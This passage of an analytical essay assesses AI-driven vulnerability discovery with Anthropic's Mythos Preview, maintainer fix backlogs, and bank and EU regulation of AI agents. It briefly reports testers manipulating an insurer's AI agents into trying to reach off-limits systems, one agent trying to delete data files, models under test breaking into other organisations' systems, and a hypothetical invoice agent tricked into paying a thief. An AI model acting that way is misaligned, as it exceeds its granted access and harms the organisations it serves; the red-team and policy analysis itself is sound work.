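The last row is also ambiguous. The dashboard describes these as fixes that maintainers have "created and released", while Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) requires only that a patch has "landed" after the report. The second definition could include fixes that are in the main code but not yet in a released version.

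Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, has checked these figures several times. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) calculated in September that only 9.8% of 26,153 findings had reached a maintainer and 0.8% had been fixed. The 0.8% comes from 202 repairs marked in Anthropic's ledger, its public list of individual findings. Anthropic's dashboard gave 421 repairs at the time, which would make the share 1.6%. Garrity rightly pointed out that the two did not match, and they still don't. In November the ledger had 217 repairs and the dashboard 629.

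Both percentages also divide repairs by unchecked candidates, including some that maintainers had not been told about. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the findings they had received by November. That is still low, though many of the reports were recent. In May, Anthropic also pointed to recent reporting to explain why only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported had been patched, but it admitted that it was adding to an overloaded system.

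The backlog of unreported candidates has grown much as in the worked example. In June, Garrity noted in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that 1,596 of 23,019 candidates had reached maintainers in roughly 60 days, and estimated that reporting the whole list would take 2.4 years at that pace. The number of unreported candidates rose from about 21,400 in May to about 32,900 in November, or by roughly 2,100 a month, because Anthropic's models added nearly 2,800 candidates a month while its count of reported findings, from which it later removed duplicates, grew by only about 650. Some of the unreported candidates will turn out to be false or duplicates, so the number of real flaws waiting is smaller.

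Delay also wastes work. By September, Garrity had found 18 published cases in which the project had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

VulnCheck's November update, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), questions how Anthropic can claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real when it has marked 1,654 as duplicates and withdrawn 419. The duplicates are compatible with that rate because Anthropic counts a duplicate of a real bug as real, but this makes the rate a poor guide to how useful the reports are. The rate also excludes the 3,225 findings that went to maintainers without a firm's review.

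The ledger's 217 repairs come only from the open-source scan, but *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presented them as the result of the whole project. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Mozilla made more than 217 repairs to a single version of Firefox.

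### How serious the flaws are

Garrity also compared severity ratings for the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way, so the maintainers agreed with at most 56% of Claude's serious ratings. In May, the outside firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated serious, and confirmed a slightly higher share, 62.4%.

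In May, Mythos rated 6,202 of 23,019 candidate flaws (27%) as serious. The share in Garrity's comparison is much higher, at nine in ten, partly because Anthropic prioritises the worst-looking flaws for review and reporting, so those are the ones maintainers get to rate.

If a company used the model to rank 500 monthly findings and it marked 27% as serious, the company would have 135 to fix first, well within its capacity of 200. About 84 of them would deserve the rating. The programmers would spend some time on overrated flaws but still do much better than by choosing at random. The greater danger is that the model rates a serious flaw as minor. It is hard to estimate from these figures how often that happens, because the May check covered only flaws the model had rated as serious.

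Garrity suspects that Claude is giving generic ratings rather than following instructions from a specialist. The ledger doesn't include the details behind each score, so he can't test this. A company could improve on a generic rating with facts the model may not have, such as whether the faulty program is connected to the internet.

### Firefox's 271 repairs

Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 bugs that it fixed in version 150 of its Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that an attacker could trigger the bug through ordinary activity, such as a visit to a web page. Mozilla bases the rating on the kind of crash and does not usually build an exploit to test whether an attack would work.

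The 271 bugs were real defects that Mozilla thought worth fixing, but a working attack on just one of them would rarely be enough to take over a computer. Firefox runs each site's code in a restricted process called a sandbox, so an attacker generally needs to chain several flaws together.

A count of CVE numbers would have shown very little of this work. Mozilla used only three CVE numbers to cover the 316 bugs that it had found internally by various methods and fixed in Firefox 150. VulnCheck's November total of 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, is therefore a poor measure of how many flaws the models have helped to fix.

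Mozilla's experience also shows that an organisation can increase its capacity to fix flaws. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code, and others tested the fixes and managed the releases. Mozilla had already built a system that removed duplicates and tracked each bug until its fix was released, so it could switch to Mythos Preview without building a new one.

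The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing programs, had no such staff. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) writes that he signed up for Anthropic's free scanner for open-source projects in October and received 372 reports two weeks later. He could reproduce every one and noticed no false positives. But he maintains more than a million lines of code largely alone, as a hobby, and his policy is to fix and disclose known vulnerabilities within 24 hours. At an hour per bug, fixing all 372 would take more than nine working weeks.

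Companies that repair their own code are in a better position than he is. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to customers not having to wait for volunteers. These results support Marcus's distinction between large and small organisations, but they also suggest that owning the code matters as much as size.

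### Whether Mythos is as good as Anthropic claimed

At launch, sceptics had good reasons to doubt Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Garrity could find only one CVE in the company's research that it publicly credited to the model. In another test, all eight open models also identified one of the headline flaws, although recognising one known flaw doesn't show that a model can find hundreds of unknown ones.

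Anthropic's exploit results were also less impressive than they first looked. Mythos Preview achieved full control in 72.4% of attempts against an imitation of Firefox with weaker protections. Without the two most exploitable bugs, the rate fell below 5%.

Mythos's first results disappointed the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of the five flaws it reported, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. The developers later decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner did not describe vulnerabilities.

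Mozilla said it had seen no bug that "an elite human researcher" could not have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. What was new was the speed. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had produced 22 confirmed security bugs, less than a tenth of the 271 found with Mythos. But Mozilla also built much better software for directing the model and testing its findings between the two searches, so the comparison exaggerates how much of the improvement came from Mythos.

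*Mythos* (2026), by the British security company NCC Group, took a similar view in April, calling the model "an evolution, not a revolution" and stressing the importance of the software around the model. NCC Group also expected other AI companies to match the model's abilities quickly.

Since then, strong evidence has emerged that Mythos can find real flaws. Firefox's developers fixed bugs that had survived for 15 and 20 years, and the wolfSSL flaw was a critical one in a library known for its security. In radare2, the model found 372 flaws after the maintainer had fixed everything an OpenAI security tool had reported. Sceptics can still question how severe and useful the flaws are. Of the 442 CVEs, VulnCheck knows of only two that attackers have exploited. That might mean most of the flaws were unattractive to attackers, or that projects fixed them in time.

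Who is right about Mythos makes little difference to the backlog, because several other models can now produce both true and false reports of flaws. Maintainers have to spend time on the false reports as well as repair the flaws that the true ones identify.

### What security chiefs can change first

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, responded within a week of Mythos Preview's announcement. On 14 April it released *The AI Vulnerability Storm* with the training organisation SANS Institute (2026) and two other groups. The guidance assumes that AI has cut the time attackers need to develop an exploit from weeks to hours. It gives security chiefs 11 priority actions, a framework for briefing their boards and a risk register. A risk register typically lists each risk with an owner and a decision on how to handle it, which makes it harder for a company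 to accept a risk by accident.

More than 60 people contributed to the guidance and over 250 security chiefs reviewed it, all in a single weekend, which shows how urgent they thought the problem was. They finished more than five weeks before Anthropic published its first counts of reports and repairs, so they could not test their advice against those counts.

NCC Group gives a more detailed order of work, though it sells security services and stands to gain if companies follow its advice. It recommends that a company start with the systems outsiders can reach over the internet and ask what would happen if somebody exploited each flaw there. For the manufacturer, a moderate flaw in the supplier website might come before a critical one in a machine that nobody can reach from outside. Named people should decide what to fix, under written rules for what to postpone or drop.

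The next step is to speed up repairs by dividing them into two queues. Small, well-understood changes that the company can easily reverse go through quickly in one, while changes that need redesign or a planned shutdown wait in the other. Otherwise, a difficult repair to the payment system could hold up 20 simple ones. NCC Group also recommends using automation to remove duplicates and find each system's owner, while keeping people responsible for the decisions.

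Some repairs prevent more than one flaw. Researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering basic objects that its more privileged code relied on. Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default instead of fixing each case. It later found many failed attempts at the same kind of escape in the records of its AI searches. In the worked example, such a change would reduce the 500 new findings a month instead of adding one to the 200 repairs.

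A company will still have unfixed flaws, so Anthropic recommends protections that do not depend on any single patch, such as multifactor authentication and stricter default settings. If a thief used an unfixed flaw in the manufacturer's supplier website to steal a clerk's password, he would still need the code from her phone to log in to the payment system.

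## What regulators and governments now ask for

Stone cites contact between Anthropic and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) as his evidence that regulators will soon expect his controls. The G20 created the FSB after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for risks that could spread across borders, and it brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, sought out Anthropic in the spring to find out what Mythos could do to banks, rather than how banks manage their own AI, which the FSB took up in a different project.

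### Warnings to banks before anyone knew of the leak

On Tuesday 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks at the Treasury in Washington. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Several banks, including Goldman Sachs and Citigroup, then began testing Mythos at the officials' urging.

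The Bank of Canada called in major lenders the next day. A week later, the model dominated discussions at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which most policymakers had expected to focus on the conflict in the Middle East. Bailey called it "a very serious challenge for all of us", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). By 20 April the FSB was gathering information about Mythos from its members, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026).

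Bloomberg reported the April leak on 21 April, so none of these officials can have been responding to press reports of it. They worried that attackers with such a model could find flaws in banks' software, and they would have had the same concern if Anthropic had kept all outsiders from accessing Mythos.

Regulators' concerns did not noticeably change after the leak. On 24 April, banks and officials at a meeting hosted by Japan's Financial Services Agency agreed to form a working group on threats from Mythos. Australia's banking supervisor held several meetings with banks, and the Bank of England put the model on the agenda of a group that prepares the financial sector for disruptions. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic for limiting access.

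But the limits also left many European banks without the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board* reported that euro-area ministers were demanding access and that Japan's largest banks had received it. Meeting the ministers' demand would give still more people access, which fits poorly with the lesson of the leak. The ministers seem to have worried more about flaws that their banks could not find than about another leak.

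### What came of the FSB's contact with Anthropic

On 18 May, Reuters reported, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic would brief the FSB, at Bailey's request, on weaknesses Mythos had found in the global financial system. An FSB spokesperson said it welcomed engagement with Anthropic and other firms. Neither side appears to have published an account of the briefing, so it is unclear what Anthropic disclosed or whether the FSB asked about the leak.

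Bailey's letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors on 31 August is the clearest public sign of what the FSB concluded. In its summary, the Financial Stability Board (2026) called the effect of advanced AI on cyber risk the most immediate concern. Bailey asked governments to support the safe release of advanced AI models, and asked financial firms to make sure they and their most important suppliers could recover from an attack. The FSB was still considering what it could do itself.

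Bailey was particularly concerned that many banks depend on the same few suppliers, so a single attack could disrupt all of them. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reported that Bailey wanted firms to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", meaning onto machines with no working software. Martin connected the letter with the summer's incidents, in which models under test had broken into other organisations' systems, but did not mention the Discord group. He also noted that software companies were issuing more patches but that nobody had yet seen widespread attacks on the newly disclosed flaws.

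None of this is an instruction for banks to log their agents' decisions or have a person approve the agents' payments, so the contact with Anthropic is weak evidence for Stone's claim.

### The FSB's twelve practices

Stone had better evidence available from the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB's members discussed guidance on the use of AI at a meeting in London on 1 June (Financial Stability Board, 2026), and on 10 June they released a draft for public comment. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes twelve practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms. The FSB did not write them in response to Mythos. Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI* reported that they do not aim to address the recent risks from the most advanced models, although some of them would help.

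The final version came out on 15 October, about four months after the draft. It resembles Stone's list in several places. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists practices for keeping records of AI use, matching human oversight to an application's risk and autonomy, and managing outside AI suppliers. Limits on an agent's access would fall under the practice on cyber security. But recording which AI systems a bank uses is less demanding than Stone's second control, because a list of systems does not show why an agent paid a particular bill.

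The report also contains a case that supports Stone better than the leak does. When a large life insurer tested its AI agents, testers found they could manipulate the agents into trying to reach off-limits systems. One agent tried to delete data files.

After the consultation, the FSB added material on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers. All twelve practices remain voluntary. Small firms can choose the ones that suit them, but any firm that follows the practices must still comply with local law. The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents the finance industry, asked the FSB for principles instead of prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026).

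Voluntary guidance can still matter to a bank, because supervisors may ask why the bank departed from it. The law firm Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicts that the practices will influence supervision, and advises firms to compare their governance with the practices and keep a central list of their AI systems. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that the FSB plans to continue its work on AI next year. So Stone was right that expectations were forming quickly, at least in finance.

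### The EU AI Act and its new dates

Binding law has moved more slowly. On 8 July, the day before TechRadar Pro published Stone's article, EU lawmakers signed a regulation that postponed the AI Act's most demanding rules.

A company's duties under the Act depend on its role and on what the AI is used for. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. Most duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used to choose job applicants, grade students or decide who gets a loan.

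Articles 12 and 14 require providers to build high-risk systems that record events automatically and that a person can understand, override and stop. The design must also help that person stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. Awareness may not be enough, since few testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, give oversight to trained people with the authority to act, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system is dangerous, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. Six months is a useful minimum, but a company that deleted its logs after six months could have missed a problem like the January incident that Anthropic discovered in August.

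A company that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. The July regulation extended some of the Act's relief, including milder penalties, to companies that have just outgrown that category.

The Act's rules for the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring and lending, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and its rules for high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. National Law Review warns companies not to mistake this for a general pause.

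Since 2 August, providers have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas the original, stricter rule required them to ensure it. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* describes two more changes that took effect on 2 December. The EU banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse, and providers of older systems had to start marking the text, images and sound those systems generate.

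### Rules for banks that do not mention agents

European banks already had to control their technology suppliers before Mythos existed. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025. It covers banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and other financial businesses, whether or not they use AI.

A financial firm must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and report major technology incidents to its supervisor. It remains responsible for complying with the law even when a supplier runs the system. Each contract must specify where the supplier will process data, how the firm can recover it and what help the supplier will give after an incident. If the service supports a critical or important function, the firm also needs the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and a plan for ending the contract without disrupting the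 firm's business.

DORA therefore requires much of what Stone recommends for suppliers. Penalties for financial firms vary by country because each EU member state sets its own.

European authorities also directly oversee the technology suppliers they consider critical. They can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of a supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The first list, from November 2025, had 19 suppliers, including the cloud companies of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic. If a bank used Claude through Amazon's cloud, the authorities would therefore have directly overseen Amazon's cloud company but not Anthropic, which made the model.

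British banks face similar expectations from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises them. Under its outsourcing guidance, banks and insurers should assess a supplier before they sign, secure audit rights for important services and plan how they would leave. Under separate guidance, banks that calculate their capital requirements with their own models should keep a list of models and have independent checks of whether they work. Neither document is a law with its own fine, but the regulator can penalise a firm for breaking the rules behind it, and the penalty has no fixed maximum.

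In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system run by a supplier in the same corporate group, and many customers could not use their accounts. British regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank supervised the supplier properly. No AI agent was involved, but Stone's advice to check suppliers matches what regulators had already enforced for years, at least for banks.

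### The invoice agent at a bank and at a small retailer

Suppose two EU companies, a bank with an annual turnover of €2 billion and a small retailer with a turnover of €5 million, each hire a contractor to build an invoice agent like the manufacturer's. Each company runs the agent under its own name, which probably makes the company a provider as well as a deployer.

| Rule | The bank | The retailer |
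|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | None, because paying suppliers' invoices is not a listed use | None, for the same reason |
| AI Act, transparency | The agent's emails must make clear that an AI system is writing; fine of up to €60 million | The same duty; fine of up to €150,000 |
| AI Act, staff knowledge | Measures to support staff who work with the agent | The same duty |
| DORA | Contracts in the register, required contract terms and reports of major incidents; national penalties | Does not apply |
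| FSB practices | Voluntary | Not meant for retailers |

Under DORA, the bank also has to decide whether the agent supports a critical or important function. Paying the bank's own suppliers probably does not count, because the bank could still serve its customers if a supplier was paid a week late. Sending customers' payments would count, and the bank would then need full audit rights and a tested way to replace the agent's supplier.

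A change of use could also trigger the AI Act's duties on logs and oversight. If the bank let the same model decide which individuals get loans, those duties would apply from 2 December 2027. They would also apply to the retailer if it used its model to choose between job applicants, however small the business was.

Almost nothing in these rules requires the retailer to adopt Stone's four controls for the invoice agent. If a thief tricks the agent into paying €5,000, the retailer loses the money but has probably broken none of the rules in the table. Data protection law would matter if the thief also obtained personal details. The retailer would answer to a national authority for its use of AI, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) leaves most deployers under national supervision.

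Stone's readers outside finance should therefore doubt that regulators are about to ask for these controls. The retailer's best reason to limit its agent's payments is to avoid losing money.

### The White House accord

The US government has focused on the companies that supply AI. On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the accord covers current systems as well as future ones.

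On 3 December, Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, so until then each auditor may have to choose what to check.

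The accord places no duties on the bank or the retailer. It could help them indirectly if the auditors examined who can access a model and customers could read the results, but none of its deadlines is for publishing anything. The auditors will check contractors' accounts, like the one behind the April leak, only if the standards cover contractors and the companies keep a promise that no law enforces.

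### Whether early controls are worth the cost

Stone gave no figures for his claim that early controls speed up AI purchases and ease conversations with regulators. Lawyers give similar advice about regulators. Conventus Law recommends that companies keep talking to them and have evidence ready of how they made and controlled their decisions. This is sensible, since a bank with complete records can answer a supervisor's questions faster than one that has to search for them. But the lawyers give no figures either, and like Stone, they have services to sell.

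TSB's case shows that poor oversight of a supplier can be expensive. Besides the fines, the bank paid customers £32.7 million in compensation. But one failed project is not enough evidence that early controls usually pay for themselves, because most companies with weak controls never have a failure that large.

The evidence on the cost of complying is somewhat better. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a provider would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to make a typical high-risk system, worth about €170,000, comply. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. A company using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

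Those estimates now look too low. In the July regulation, EU lawmakers acknowledged that the burden had been "heavier than expected", and blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. They also found that the original duty to train staff burdened smaller companies in particular. They gave no new figures, so the size of the error is unknown.

The invoice agent is not high-risk, but the Commission's estimate gives a rough idea of what careful oversight costs. If the bank receives 300 invoices a week and a clerk needs six minutes for each, the agent saves up to 30 hours of work a week, worth about €47,000 a year at €30 an hour. Oversight costing €8,000 would still leave most of that saving. The retailer, with 20 invoices a week, saves at most two hours a week, or about €3,100 a year. Even at €5,000, the same oversight would cost more than the agent saves,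 so the retailer would do better to keep paying its bills by hand or let the agent prepare payments for the owner to send.

The EU's delay also affects when it makes sense to spend money on compliance. A company that prepared for August 2026 finished 16 months early and may need to redo some of the work when the missing standards arrive. Much of that work should still be useful, because White & Case notes that the delay gives companies more time but doesn't much reduce what they must eventually do. A payment limit or a separate account for each contractor is worth having now because it prevents losses whatever the final law says. Detailed paperwork for a high-risk system can reasonably wait until the company knows which standard it has to meet.
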